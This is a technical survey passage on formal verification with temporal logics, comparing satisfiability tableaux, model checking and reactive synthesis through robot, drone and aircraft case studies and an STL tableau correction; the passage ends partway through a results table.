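CTL satisfiability cannot be reduced efficiently to model checking. Abuin, Bolotov and colleagues (2022), in *Tableaux and Sequent Calculi for CTL and ECTL*, point out that CTL model checking is P-complete, so it takes only polynomial time, while CTL satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete and takes exponential time in the worst case. A CTL satisfiability procedure can still do model checking, but it may take exponential time on a problem that a model checker solves quickly. For LTL, both problems are PSPACE-complete, and each reduces to the other.

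### Writing the system model as a formula

The opposite reduction turns a system model into a formula S, so that checking the model against R becomes testing whether S entails R. In *Towards Certified Model Checking for PLTL Using One-Pass Tableaux* (Abuin, Bolotov and colleagues, 2019), S has two parts. Init is a formula without temporal operators that describes the initial states. TR describes the permitted transitions with a set of formulas of the form G(…), in which X may appear only directly before a literal.

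Consider a counter that starts at 0, counts up to N and then jumps back to N/2. For N = 4, its values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2 and so on. With one proposition for each value, S is the conjunction of:

- Init = c₀ ∧ ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ ∧ ¬c₃ ∧ ¬c₄
- G(c₀ → X c₁)
- G((c₁ ∨ c₄) → X c₂)
- G(c₂ → X c₃)
- G(c₃ → X c₄)
- a formula G(…) which states that exactly one of the five propositions is true.

To check the requirement G F c₀, that the counter keeps returning to 0, we run the tree tableau on S ∧ F G ¬c₀. The transitions fix the counter's values, so branches can differ only in when G ¬c₀ starts to hold, and it can start at step 1. At step 5 the counter is at 2 again, the label is the same as at step 2, and no eventuality is outstanding, so the LOOP rule ticks the branch. The requirement fails, and the counterexample is 0, 1 and then 2, 3, 4 repeated forever.

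Does it keep returning to 2? Now the formula is S ∧ F G ¬c₂, and every starting point for G ¬c₂ leads to a contradiction:

| Step | Value | If G ¬c₂ starts to hold here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | contradiction at step 2 |
| 1 | 1 | contradiction at step 2 |
| 2 | 2 | contradiction at once |
| 3 | 3 | contradiction at step 5 |
| 4 | 4 | contradiction at step 5 |
| 5 | 2 | contradiction at once |
| 6 | 3 | contradiction at step 8 |
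| 7 | 4 | contradiction at step 8 |
| 8 | 2 | contradiction at once |

The remaining branch postpones G ¬c₂ at every step. Its label at step 2 recurs at steps 5 and 8 with no eventuality fulfilled in between, so PRUNE crosses the branch at step 8. The tableau is closed, so the requirement holds.

A model checker answers the same question with a two-state automaton for F G ¬c₂. Pairing its states with the counter's five states gives ten pairs, of which eight are reachable. These eight are the pre-states that Wolper's graph tableau builds for S ∧ F G ¬c₂, if we leave out nodes in which the counter would need two values at once. With the same nodes left out, the tree tableau has 18 poised nodes, because it copies a label each time a new branch reaches it. The gap widens as the counter grows, and for N = 100 there are 200 reachable pairs but 3,978 poised nodes in the tree.

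The context-based tableaux described earlier have the advantage that, when closed, they turn into proofs. Abuin and colleagues use this kind and leave the propositional work to a SAT solver, which supplies the possible next states one at a time.

An example shows why an engineer might want a proof that a property holds. A system should pass through the states a, b, c and d and then return to a, and it may also stay in b for a while. A misprint in the specification sends it from c back to b instead of on to d. The engineer checks X G ¬a, "the system never returns to a", expecting it to fail. It holds, because the misprinted system can never get back to a. An ordinary model checker would output "yes" without explaining why. The closed tableau contains the sequence a, b, c, b, which shows the wrong transition.

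Abuin and colleagues also translate the closed tableau into a proof that the proof assistant Isabelle checks independently. They argue that this matters for safety-critical products because standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles require developers to consider how a bug in a tool could affect the product's safety.

### What each method costs and what its answer covers

If a system model has m states and R has length l, the combination has at most m × 2^O(l) pairs. Model checking therefore takes time proportional to the size of the system model and exponential only in the length of the requirement, which is usually short. The tableau for S ∧ ¬R can be exponential in the length of the whole formula, and S may have hundreds of conjuncts.

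This comparison makes model checking look better than it is, because m can be enormous. A system with n independent true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ states, a problem known as state explosion, while a formula for the same system may grow only in proportion to n. When both methods start from an equally compact description, their worst cases are similar, and a tool's search strategy matters more than which method it uses.

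Apart from cost, the main differences are these:

| | Model checking | Tableau test of S ∧ ¬R |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer supplies | a system model and R | formulas for S and R |
| What a "yes" covers | every run of one system model | every system whose traces all satisfy S |
| Evidence for a "yes" | usually only the answer | a closed tableau, which some rule systems turn into a proof |
| What a "no" comes with | a run of the system model that breaks R | a trace that S permits and R forbids |

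The second row matters most early in a design, because S can be incomplete. The introduction's proof of F open, for example, used only F deliver and R3, which leave nearly everything about the robot undecided. A system model can also leave choices undecided, but its author has to define its states before checking any property.

The drawback of this freedom is that a contradictory S entails everything. A system model in which every state has a successor always has at least one run, so it avoids this problem, but passing a model check can still be uninformative. Rozier and Vardi give the example of G(b₁ → F b₂) where b₁ and b₂ are logically equivalent. The formula is then valid, so every system model satisfies it, correct or not, and the usual vacuity checks do not detect this. They therefore recommend the satisfiability checks on R and ¬R described earlier before model checking.

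Both methods check a description rather than the robot itself, so even after a positive result, somebody has to establish separately that the description fits the robot and its surroundings.

### Model checking a home assistant

The Care-O-bot is a commercially available mobile robot with an arm and a tray, which researchers have tried as a household assistant in an ordinary suburban house near Hatfield. A database of 31 default behaviours, such as telling the resident that the fridge door is open, controls its decisions. Each behaviour has a priority between 0 and 90, and some can be interrupted when the conditions for a higher-priority behaviour become true.

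Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, translated these behaviours by hand into a NuSMV model with 130,593 reachable states. They let the sensors change arbitrarily, so the doorbell could ring or the television could come on at any step. They then checked seven LTL properties:

| Property | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open and the user has not been told, the robot eventually goes to the living room and says so | false | 11.1 |
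| The same, if the robot has also scheduled the fridge alert | true | 12.3 |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | false | 7.7 |
| The same, if the robot also schedules the trip at some point | false | 9.3 |
| If someone is on the sofa with the television on, and an hour has passed, the robot eventually comes and suggests watching together | false | 11.6 |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot records this | true | 6.4 |
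| An open fridge door interrupts a trip to the kitchen, unless the tray is moving | true | 6.9 |

Dixon and colleagues predicted all seven results. The robot may respond to the doorbell instead of giving the fridge alert, because the doorbell has a higher priority, but nothing can interrupt the alert once the robot has scheduled it. Trips to the kitchen can be interrupted, so scheduling one doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete it.

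An earlier study of the same robot had proved versions of the kitchen and sofa properties in the table. In that study, a simulated person was the only source of unpredictability and did one thing at a time, and the doorbell never rang. Both properties became false when Dixon and colleagues let several things happen at once. The robot's rules had hardly changed, so the false results show that the earlier proofs depended on those restrictions on the environment.

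The model also leaves out details that a resident might care about. Dixon and colleagues removed delays of a minute or less and measured the hour before the television suggestion in 15-minute steps.

### Five model checkers and one drone

The choice of tool can determine whether an engineer gets any answer. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet compared five model checkers on the decision-making policy of a pylon-inspection drone, which its developers had already deployed on a real aircraft. The policy is a table that maps the values of 16 variables, such as the state of the battery and the radio link, to one of 17 actions. The variables can take 221,184 combinations of values.

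Dinh and Holvoet wanted to guarantee four properties: the drone lands only in landing zones, never flies without permission, always notifies the operator of certain problems, and eventually completes the inspection under normal circumstances. None of these can hold unconditionally. For example, a drone that has lost its radio link cannot notify anyone. So they began with no assumptions about the drone's surroundings. When a check produced a counterexample, they added an assumption to rule it out if that seemed reasonable, then checked again until the property held. The assumptions they added include "the link is never lost" and "if the drone keeps trying to take off, it eventually flies".

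Each tool had 20 minutes per property. Only two of them verified the full policy:

| Model checker | How it searches | Result on the full policy |
|---|---|---|
| NuSMV | sets of states as decision diagrams | all four verified, each in under 0.6 seconds |
| Alloy | SAT solver, traces of up to 50 steps | no counterexample to any of the four, 1.0 to 4.0 seconds each |
| SPIN, TLC, ProB | states one by one | none verified |

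Alloy's result is weaker than NuSMV's because Alloy would miss a counterexample longer than 50 steps. On a much smaller policy with 64 combinations, TLC and ProB verified everything Dinh and Holvoet tried, but SPIN still failed on two of three properties. Dinh and Holvoet caution against generalising from a single case.

This study also uses a model checker to answer the question a tableau answers. The NuSMV model puts no constraint on how the 16 variables change, so it is the universal model over those variables. Each action is an abbreviation for a condition on them. NuSMV then checks formulas of the form "assumptions → property", which, by the reduction above, tests whether the assumptions entail the property. Dinh and Holvoet did not try an LTL satisfiability solver, but one could have used the same formulas.

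### Model checking on board

Most model checking is done offline, before the robot moves. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, run it on the robot, a small wheeled platform with a laser scanner and a Raspberry Pi 3 computer with 1 GB of memory. When an obstacle appears, the robot builds a system model of its possible next actions from four manoeuvres, two for driving straight and one each for turning left and right. The model checker then searches for a run that violates a suitably chosen LTL property, and the robot uses this counterexample as its plan. Because the plans are finite, an automaton for finite traces is enough, and the search doesn't need to look for accepting cycles.

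Earlier work had connected SPIN to a simulated car in the same way. SPIN checked the model in only about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging messages with the simulator brought the delay to about three seconds, so Chandler and colleagues wrote their own small model checker. They report that, in a cul-de-sac and a playground scenario, the robot avoided obstacles more efficiently than one that could plan only a single manoeuvre ahead.

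Wolper used a trace in the same way when he extracted a program from the tableau graph. Here, the robot's laser scan supplies the model, so nobody has to describe the surroundings in formulas.

### Which one to use, and when

Klimek, whose generated specifications for business processes the previous section examined, favours deduction because model checking explores states, whereas a proof can cover infinite computations. This is a weak argument against model checking for LTL, because an accepting cycle represents an infinite run, and a search that finds no such cycle covers all the infinite runs of the system model. Tableaux handle infinite computations in the same way, through repeated labels.

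The argument from proofs is better, but model checkers can produce proofs too. Abuin and colleagues cite methods that extract a proof from a successful model-checking run, and an automata-based model checker that others have verified in Isabelle. They object that extracting proofs needs extra machinery alongside the search for counterexamples, while their tableau finds either a proof or a counterexample in one procedure.

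Model checking is much more common in robotics. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, in *Verification for space robotics*, summarise a survey of papers published from 2007 to 2018 on the formal specification and verification of autonomous robots, which counted 32 uses of model checking and 3 of theorem proving. They suggest that model checking is easy to explain to stakeholders as "exhaustive testing", while theorem provers are hard for non-experts to operate.

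That reason applies less to tableaux than to provers that need a person to guide them, since an LTL tableau runs without help. Writing S is still hard. The survey found 33 uses of state-transition descriptions for the system and only 6 of logic, but 32 uses of logic for the properties. Roboticists apparently find it natural to describe a robot as states and transitions, and to use logic only for what it must achieve. The reduction to Init and TR could make S easier to write, because a program can produce those formulas from a transition table. However, the survey stops in 2018 and counts what researchers published, so it is not evidence that model checking gives better answers.

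The stage of the project often determines which method to use. At the beginning, engineers have requirements but no system model to check. A satisfiability test can already find contradictions, and Rozier and Vardi stress that engineers will want to repeat it each time they add or refine a requirement. Once they have described the intended behaviour, even partially, they can test whether it entails further requirements. Model checking becomes possible when there is a design with definite states and transitions, and is then usually the more convenient way to check whether the design meets the same requirements.

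A satisfiability test also treats the system as closed, so the trace it finds may depend on customers who make no requests and doors that open at the right moment. Rozier and Vardi note that testing whether an open system, which must handle inputs it does not choose, can satisfy the same requirements is a stronger check but requires much more computation.

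## Consistent specifications that no controller can carry out

Two of the delivery robot's requirements, R2 = G(request → F deliver) and R3 = G(deliver → open), are consistent. Both hold if, for example, somebody asks for a parcel at step 0 and the robot hands it over through an open door at step 1. But the robot doesn't control the door. If a request arrives and the door is shut from then on, R2 requires a delivery that R3 forbids, so the robot breaks one of them whatever it does.

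A satisfiability test cannot find this problem, because the solver can set open to true. To find it, we have to specify who controls what. Suppose the robot controls dock and deliver, and the environment, meaning everything outside the robot, controls low, request and open. A specification is realizable if some controller can meet it whatever the environment does. Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of such a controller. Pnueli and Roni Rosner first studied it in 1989, and roboticists later adopted it because, as Manganaris and colleagues note, robot controllers make similar computational demands.

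R1 = G(low → F dock) and R4 = G ¬dock are consistent, but adding F low makes them inconsistent. Even without F low, they are not realizable together, because the environment can let the battery run low.

Some propositions do not clearly belong to either the system or the environment. Tumova and colleagues give the example "the robot is at a safe distance from a human", which depends on both. The battery is similar, since its charge depends partly on what the robot does. Assigning the proposition low to the environment is a cautious simplification.

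Most specifications are realizable only under assumptions about the environment. For R2 and R3, it is enough to assume that the door is open infinitely often:

G F open → (R2 ∧ R3)

A controller can meet this by delivering exactly at the steps where the door is open. R3 then always holds, and R2 holds because the door is always open at some point after a request. This controller also delivers parcels that nobody requested, which neither requirement forbids.

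If the assumption is false, the implication is true whatever the robot does. An assumption that can never hold therefore makes any specification realizable, just as a contradictory specification entails every requirement. So engineers need to check the assumptions for consistency too.

### Taking turns

Hermo, Lucio and Sánchez (2022), in *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications*, define realizability using a game. At each step, the environment chooses the values of its propositions, and then the system chooses the values of its own. An infinite play produces a trace, and the system wins if that trace satisfies the specification. A strategy for the system determines its next move from everything that has happened so far. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins every play.

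Satisfiability is the same game with one player choosing both the inputs and the outputs. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) illustrates the difference with a component whose integer output must always be half its integer input. This requirement is consistent, since an input of 2 allows an output of 1, but it is unrealizable because the input may be 3, and no integer is half of 3.

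It is not enough that every behaviour of the environment has some matching behaviour of the system. Give the delivery robot an indicator light, and consider the requirement

G(light ↔ X request)

The formula G(light ↔ X request) requires the light to be on exactly when a request will arrive at the next step. Every sequence of requests has a correct sequence of light settings, but no controller can produce it without knowing whether a request will come next. The similar formula G(X light ↔ X request) is realizable, because the controller only has to switch on the light at the same step as the request.

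Realizability also depends on the order of moves within a step. Suppose the robot had to commit to a delivery before it could see the door. The environment could make a request, leave the door open until the robot first tried to deliver, shut it for that step and reopen it afterwards. The door would be open infinitely often, but the robot would break R3 if it ever tried to deliver and R2 if it never did. The specification would be unrealizable even with the assumption.

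Testing realizability is harder than testing satisfiability. For full LTL it is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the running time must grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, with the length n of the formula. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, as in model checking. The other arises because such an automaton may guess, as the one for ¬R1 does, and in a game the right guess can depend on moves the environment has not made yet. The usual method therefore needs an automaton that never guesses, which can be exponentially larger again.

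### A cheaper fragment

Robotics researchers often avoid the double exponential by using a fragment of LTL called Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1). Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe its form as an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees by the system. Each side may contain:

- initial conditions, which have no temporal operators
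- step rules of the form G(…), which relate each step to the next
- goals of the form G F(…).

Synthesis for GR(1) takes only singly exponential time. Hermo and colleagues describe its algorithm as polynomial, but they mean polynomial in the number of game states, which can grow exponentially with the number of propositions.

The assumption G F open and the requirement R3 are already in this form. R2 is not, but we can rewrite it with an extra proposition, owed, which becomes true at the step after an unanswered request and stays true until the step after a delivery. Step rules define owed, and R2 becomes the goal G F ¬owed.

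### A tableau with two players

Hermo and colleagues' tableau method for realizability, the first they knew of, works on safety specifications, in which every eventuality has a deadline. Any violation of such a specification occurs within finitely many steps, so the environment wins by reaching a position where the system has no permitted reply. The method therefore needs no rule against endless postponement.

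The ordinary rules wrongly accept G(light ↔ X request). One branch contains light and X request at step 0, starts step 1 with request already true, and then returns to the original formula. The branch looks acceptable, but it fixes the value of request, which the environment should choose. Closing every branch that starts a step with an environment proposition already settled would correctly reject this formula. It would also reject G(X light ↔ X request), which is realizable, because the ordinary rules split the branch at step 0 into "both at the next step" and "neither at the next step", before the environment has chosen.

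Hermo and colleagues avoid this by keeping choices about the future together until the step where the players make them. At each step, the tableau rewrites what the specification permits as a list of moves. Each move combines some literals about the present with one formula about the future, which may contain several alternatives joined by "or". Any two moves disagree on some literal, so the present values fit at most one move. Hermo and colleagues call this the terse normal form.

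The tableau then treats the two players differently:

1. If the environment has a choice that fits no move, the node closes.
2. Otherwise, the tableau looks for a minimal set of moves that together answer every choice of the environment. There may be several such sets, and the system needs only one that succeeds.
3. Within the chosen set, every move must succeed, because the environment's choice can force any of them.

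A branch succeeds when it starts a step that demands nothing more than an earlier step on the branch did.

Consider R3 together with a version of R2 that allows one step of delay:

G((request → (deliver ∨ X deliver)) ∧ (deliver → open))

The permitted moves are:

| Move | Now | At the next step |
|---|---|---|
| a | deliver, open | no new demand |
| b | ¬deliver, ¬request | no new demand |
| c | ¬deliver, request | deliver |

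Moves b and c form the only minimal set that answers every combination of request and open. Move a is unnecessary because it does not apply when the door is shut. With the door shut, the system needs c to answer a request, so the specification is unrealizable if c fails.

Move b leads back to the original formula and succeeds. Move c leads to a step that also requires deliver, where the only permitted move is to deliver with the door open. No permitted move covers the case where the door is shut, so this node closes, and so does the whole tableau. The environment can therefore win by making a request while the door is shut and keeping it shut for one more step. The ordinary tableau accepts the same formula because a trace with no requests satisfies it.

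Hermo and colleagues prove that the tableau closes exactly when the environment has a winning strategy. If it stays open, it yields a controller in the form of a finite state machine. The rules also treat a time-limited "always" as one formula instead of writing out its steps. The tableau can therefore establish within two steps that a controller can keep a light on for 2¹⁰⁰ steps after each request, whereas automata-based methods would have to expand the interval. However, they had not yet implemented the method, and it does not cover R2 itself, which has no deadline.

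### Checking an aircraft's requirements

FRET, NASA's requirements tool, translates restricted English into temporal logic and checks whether the result is realizable. The user declares each variable as an input, controlled by the environment, or an output, controlled by the system. FRET then passes the requirements to the model checkers JKind and Kind 2, which can handle numbers as well as propositions.

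In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues (2023) describe its use on a design for an electric aircraft that takes off and lands on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings. The 53 requirements took eight months of part-time work. They concern the landing, when the aircraft slows from wing-borne flight through two intermediate modes until the rotors carry all its weight. It can enter this last mode only after a pilot or an automatic system has switched on hover control.

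At first, hover control was an input. The requirements were unrealizable because the environment could leave it off forever, so Pressburger and colleagues made it an output. The later positive results therefore assume that whoever operates the switch cooperates, and they do not cover a pilot who forgets to turn it on.

The next conflict involved a deadline. The aircraft starts at 120 knots, its speed changes by at most 10 knots per step, and the last mode requires a ground speed of at most 20 knots. FRET found the requirement to reach that mode unrealizable within 10 steps but realizable within 11, because the aircraft needs ten steps to slow down and one more to change mode. No requirement mentioned any input at this stage, so the environment had no influence and a satisfiability test would have given the same answers.

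Pressburger and colleagues then added wind as an input, so ground speed became airspeed plus wind speed, and assumed that the wind never exceeds 30 knots in either direction. They expected the requirements to be unrealizable, since a strong tailwind would keep the ground speed above 20 knots. FRET reported that they were realizable. The example run met them with a negative airspeed, which meant that the aircraft was flying backwards.

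Once the airspeed had to be non-negative, the specification was unrealizable, even with 16 steps allowed. Strengthening the assumption to a maximum wind of 20 knots made it realizable within 13 steps. The aircraft takes 12 steps to reduce its airspeed to zero, at which point no permitted wind can push its ground speed above 20 knots. It changes mode in the 13th step.

A specification can also be realizable but incomplete. An early version of the requirements was realizable, but in one example run the aircraft went directly from wing-borne to rotor-borne flight, because the requirements did not make it stay in a mode when no condition for leaving that mode applied. The team added the missing rules and extended FRET to display example runs for realizable specifications.

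Engineers have found conflicts in other systems in the same way. For the flight control system in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, the tool AGREE found two requirements that no implementation could meet together when two particular failure signals were both true. Both the engineers who drafted the requirements and those who formalized them had missed the conflict. According to Pressburger and colleagues, AGREE's algorithm can report a conflict where there is none, but the experts who wrote these requirements agreed that this conflict was real and fixed it by deciding which requirement takes precedence.

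*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies FRET to a robot that helps people dress. The check found two conflicts, both caused by a variable that becomes true whenever an ambiguity or a risk is present. The team changed the requirements and ran the check again but did not report whether the changes resolved the conflicts. The check ignores any probabilities in the requirements.

### Winning by breaking an assumption

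Even a realizable specification can produce a useless controller. Conner and colleagues synthesize supervisors, programs that decide which of a robot's capabilities, such as moving or grasping, to use next. Each capability reports whether it has completed or failed, and the environment controls this report. If the environment may report failure every time, no supervisor can guarantee that it will finish its task. The specification must therefore include an assumption about failures, but one that looks reasonable can still allow a useless controller.

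The delivery robot can show how. Suppose that the door opens only at the step after the robot knocks, that somebody inside may ignore a knock, and that the robot must log each failed attempt before knocking again. We want to assume that persistent knocking eventually works, and might write

G F(knock → X open)

This assumption is too weak. The formula knock → X open is true at every step where the robot is logging instead of knocking, so the assumption holds even if nobody ever opens the door.

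A natural repair is to add a proposition, waiting, which is true from the first knock until the door opens, and to assume

G F(waiting → X open)

If the robot keeps knocking, the door must now open eventually. But the robot can also knock once, find the door still shut and never knock again. Then waiting stays true and the door can no longer open, so the assumption is false. The robot has satisfied the specification without delivering anything, because the false assumption releases it from its goals, though not from step rules such as R3. This is a correct result, since the synthesis program looks for any winning strategy and the specification doesn't favour one in which the robot keeps trying.

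Conner and colleagues found this behaviour in a supervisor for a simulated robot that delivers food to a table. The supervisor could enter a cycle of three states in which it repeatedly tried to put an item down but never moved. Its flag for an unfinished move stayed true, so the environment could not satisfy its assumption, and no transition led from the cycle to the end of the task.

A consistency check on the assumptions would not reveal this, because they are satisfiable even though the controller can make them false. Specifications that rule this out are called well-separated. Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert showed earlier how to test for this by replacing the system's guarantees with a goal that can never be met. If the system can still win, it must be forcing the environment to break an assumption. The original assumption about the door, G F open, passes this test because the environment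 can open the door whatever the robot does.

### Auditing the controller

The well-separation test examines the specification, so a risk it detects may not appear in the synthesized controller. Conner and colleagues therefore also audit the controller, which is a finite state machine. The audit checks for states with no way forward and for violations of the rule that each use of a capability produces exactly one reported outcome. It can also enforce a limit on consecutive failures. It then checks for traps, groups of states that the controller can cycle through forever with no path to the goal.

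The search for traps resembles rule E3 in Wolper's graph tableau, which deletes a node if it contains an eventuality that no path from the node fulfils. Like E3, it checks only whether some path succeeds, so a controller passes if the goal remains reachable, even if some run could loop forever without reaching it.

Conner and colleagues compared two ways of handling failures:

- In the Fair-Outcome version, the environment promises that repeated attempts eventually succeed, with or without a memory flag like waiting.
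- In the System-Goal version, the environment promises nothing about success. The supervisor must infinitely often either reach its goal or see an attempt fail. If only finitely many attempts fail, it must therefore reach the goal.

The System-Goal version also has a loophole, since failures that recur forever excuse the supervisor even if other attempts succeed in between. The supervisor cannot use this loophole by giving up, because only attempts can fail.

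They tested these versions in four domains: a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, the simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. The coffee maker and the delivery robot each had a simpler and a more detailed model, which made six comparisons. In each comparison, they also represented the choice of capability in the specification in two ways, using either one proposition per capability or a single number in binary. Synthesis was usually faster with the binary version.

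Only the System-Goal version without memory flags produced executable supervisors in all six comparisons under both representations. The Fair-Outcome version with memory flags caused the traps, but not in every case. For the more detailed coffee maker, it failed the well-separation test, but every supervisor synthesized from it passed the audit. Synthesis from it was also slow for the quadcopter, where one problem did not finish within 24 hours on the original computer and took 16.6 hours on a much faster one. Conner and colleagues recommend using the System-Goal version without memory flags and auditing every controller.

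The quadcopter then flew under audited supervisors. Its task was to plan and fly a route through four gates and return home. It completed the mission in normal flights, and when its position tracking dropped out, the supervisor followed the failure-handling branch that the audit had checked. These flights show that the supervisor works with real flight software, but the audit does not cover message delays, timing or the aircraft's physical behaviour. The quadcopter audit also counted a programmed "failed" ending as reaching the goal, so passing meant that the supervisor could always still end the mission, successfully or not.

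## Requirements with deadlines and measured quantities

LTL cannot directly express a duration or a quantity such as a speed or a distance. R1 = G(low → F dock) sets no deadline for docking, and its true-or-false proposition low stands for a battery reading that falls gradually. Several extensions of LTL add time limits or numbers. Each makes satisfiability harder to decide, and some make it undecidable, so no program can answer correctly for every formula.

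Nested X can extend the two-step version of R1 to longer deadlines. If D₀ is dock and Dₙ₊₁ is dock ∨ X Dₙ, then G(low → D₅) requires the robot to dock within five steps whenever its battery is low. Written out, D₅ contains six copies of dock. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a one-hour deadline needs 36,001 copies.

The tableau can grow much faster than the formula. Every step with a low battery starts its own countdown, so while the robot stays away from its dock, a poised label can contain any subset of X D₀ to X D₄. A deadline of five steps gives 32 subsets, and a deadline of 20 gives more than a million. Only the countdown closest to expiring matters, since docking in time for it meets all the other deadlines, but the tableau method treats labels with different subsets as different.

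Measured quantities cause a separate problem. Propositions can represent fixed thresholds on one signal, as in Narizzano and colleagues' check of a robot arm. But a limit on the sum of two speeds would need another proposition, and extra formulas stating everything that arithmetic implies about it.

### Signal Temporal Logic

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) replaces propositions with constraints on measured signals and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals. In the discrete-time version used here, a signal gives each variable a real value at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. A basic constraint compares a linear combination of variables with a constant, as in battery < 20 or speed + 2·load > 7. The temporal operators work as follows:

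- F[a,b] A is true at step t when A is true at some step from t+a to t+b.
- G[a,b] A is true at step t when A is true at every step from t+a to t+b.
- A U[a,b] B is true at step t when B is true at some step j from t+a to t+b, and A is true from t up to and including j.

LTL's until, by contrast, lets A fail at the step where B becomes true. Propositions such as dock can still be written as signals that equal 1 when the proposition is true.

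The docking requirement becomes G[0,36000](battery < 20 → F[0,5] dock). Extending the deadline from five steps to an hour adds only four digits.

Every operator has an upper bound, so this formula concerns only steps 0 to 36,005. No eventuality can be postponed forever, and the tableau needs neither LOOP nor PRUNE. However, a designer can require that a property hold only for the length of the mission, not for all time.

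### A tree tableau with a clock

Beatrice Melani, Ezio Bartocci and Michele Chiari adapted Reynolds's tree to this logic in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*. Each node has a time counter as well as a label. The tableau starts expanding a temporal formula when the counter reaches the start of its interval. From then on, F splits the branch into one where its condition holds now and one where it is left for later, and G adds its condition at every step. The tableau shifts the intervals of inner operators by the current time, so unfolding G[0,10] F[0,1] p at step 4 produces F[4,5] p.

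A branch fails if an eventuality has not been fulfilled by the last step of its interval, or if the constraints at one step cannot all be true. The solver Z3 checks the arithmetic. For example, it rejects a step that requires a speed to be both above 1 and below 0. It can check each step separately because the logic never compares a signal's values at different steps. A branch succeeds when no temporal formula remains.

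Suppose the robot must keep moving from step 0 to step 10 and must stop at some step up to 11:

```
G[0,10] speed > 0,  F[0,11] speed = 0
├── speed > 0,  speed = 0             fails: contradictory constraints
└── speed > 0,  stop later            poised
    ---- jump to step 10 ----
    ├── speed > 0,  speed = 0         fails: contradictory constraints
    └── speed > 0,  stop later        poised
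        ---- step 11 ----
        ├── speed = 0                 succeeds
        └── stop later                fails: step 11 was the last chance
```

Moving one step at a time would repeat the top of this tree at steps 1 to 9. No interval starts or ends at those steps, so the JUMP rule goes straight to step 10. Nested operators complicate the jump because their inner copies move along with time. The 2025 rule jumped only after the first inner copies had run out, and it shifted the remaining ones by the length of the jump.

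The paper concludes that satisfiability for this bounded logic is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the worst case requires memory exponential in the length of the formula. Exponential memory is certainly enough, but the proof that it is necessary relies on a result about metric temporal logic (MTL), which also allows operators without an upper bound. A bounded formula depends on at most exponentially many future steps, so a program can guess which constraints hold at each step and check the guess in exponential time. The problem is therefore in NEXPTIME, a class contained in EXPSPACE and probably smaller, so the completeness claim looks too strong.

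Melani and her co-authors tested nine sets of requirements against an encoding that gives Z3 a separate variable for each signal at each step. On four small sets, both methods took less than a quarter of a second. These are the other five, with times in seconds and a limit of 120:

| Requirement set | Requirements | Steps covered | Consistent? | Z3 encoding | Tableau | Tableau without jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
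| Railway crossing | 4 | 100 | no | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Powertrain | 9 | 1,250 | yes | 19.1 | 1.2 | 93.4 |
| Transmission and fuel control | 10 | 2,020 | no | 10.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Satellite attitude control | 37 | 13,799 | no | over 120 | 1.9 | over 120 |
| Aerospace software | 31 | 1,010 | yes | 14.6 | 4.9 | over 120 |

The three inconsistent sets are adapted from earlier publications, so the contradictions may have arisen in the adaptation. Jumping made the largest difference on long missions, but other shortcuts also helped. For example, the program stores the labels it has rejected and rejects any later label whose requirements are at least as strong. Without this check, it exceeded the time limit on the railway set as well.

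### A jump that skipped a contradiction

In 2026, Bartocci and Chiari, now working with Marco Zamponi and Florian Lammel, reported in *STLSat* that the JUMP rule could give wrong answers. Their example uses p for x ≥ 0 and q for x < 0:

G[0,5](p ∨ G[2,2] p) ∧ G[3,5] q

Suppose a formula requires that at each step from 0 to 5, p holds either at that step or exactly two steps later, and that q holds at steps 3 to 5. If q rules out p, then p cannot hold at step 3, so it must hold at step 5. But q must also hold at step 5, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

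The old tableau reaches step 3 with the obligation G[5,5] p, and the rule then jumps to step 5, the next interval boundary. Because the outer G is still active, the rule treats the obligation as one of a recurring series and shifts it by two steps, to G[7,7] p. At step 5, the branch again takes the option "two steps later", which also means step 7. By step 7, q no longer applies, so p can hold and the branch succeeds. No node on this branch contains both p and q at step 5.

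A contradictory specification could therefore pass as consistent. An engineer could catch this error by evaluating the formula on the signal the program returns, which does not satisfy it.

The rule could also fail in the other direction, which is harder to notice because there is no signal to check. Consider

F[0,10](b ∧ G[20,30] c) ∧ G[0,27] ¬c ∧ G[10,10] ¬b

which simplifies an example from the same paper. If b comes true at step t, then c must hold from t+20 to t+30. Since c is false up to step 27, t must be at least 8, and b is false at step 10, so only steps 8 and 9 work. A jump from step 0 to step 10 misses both, and the program reports a contradiction where there is none.

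For each constraint inside a formula, the repaired rule computes the interval of steps in which the constraint could appear. If the interval of a constraint that an active formula keeps producing overlaps the interval of a constraint from elsewhere, the tableau moves one step at a time. Otherwise it may jump, but no further than the next interval boundary or the first step at which two such constraints could both appear. In the first example, the outer G can produce p at step 5 while q applies until step 5, so the intervals overlap and the tableau finds the contradiction by taking single steps. In the second, it takes single steps as far as step 8, where the branch succeeds.

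The 2025 paper had included proofs that its rule was sound and complete. This time, the team also formalized its proofs in the proof assistant Lean, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The tableau without jumps was already correct.

### What the correction costs

The team reran the benchmarks on one machine, with the same 120-second limit. The new program, written in Rust, has three engines: the repaired tableau, an encoding with one variable per signal and step, and an encoding in first-order logic that expresses the intervals with "for all" and "there exists". Times are again in seconds:

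| Requirement set | Old tableau | Repaired tableau | Step-by-step encoding | First-order encoding |
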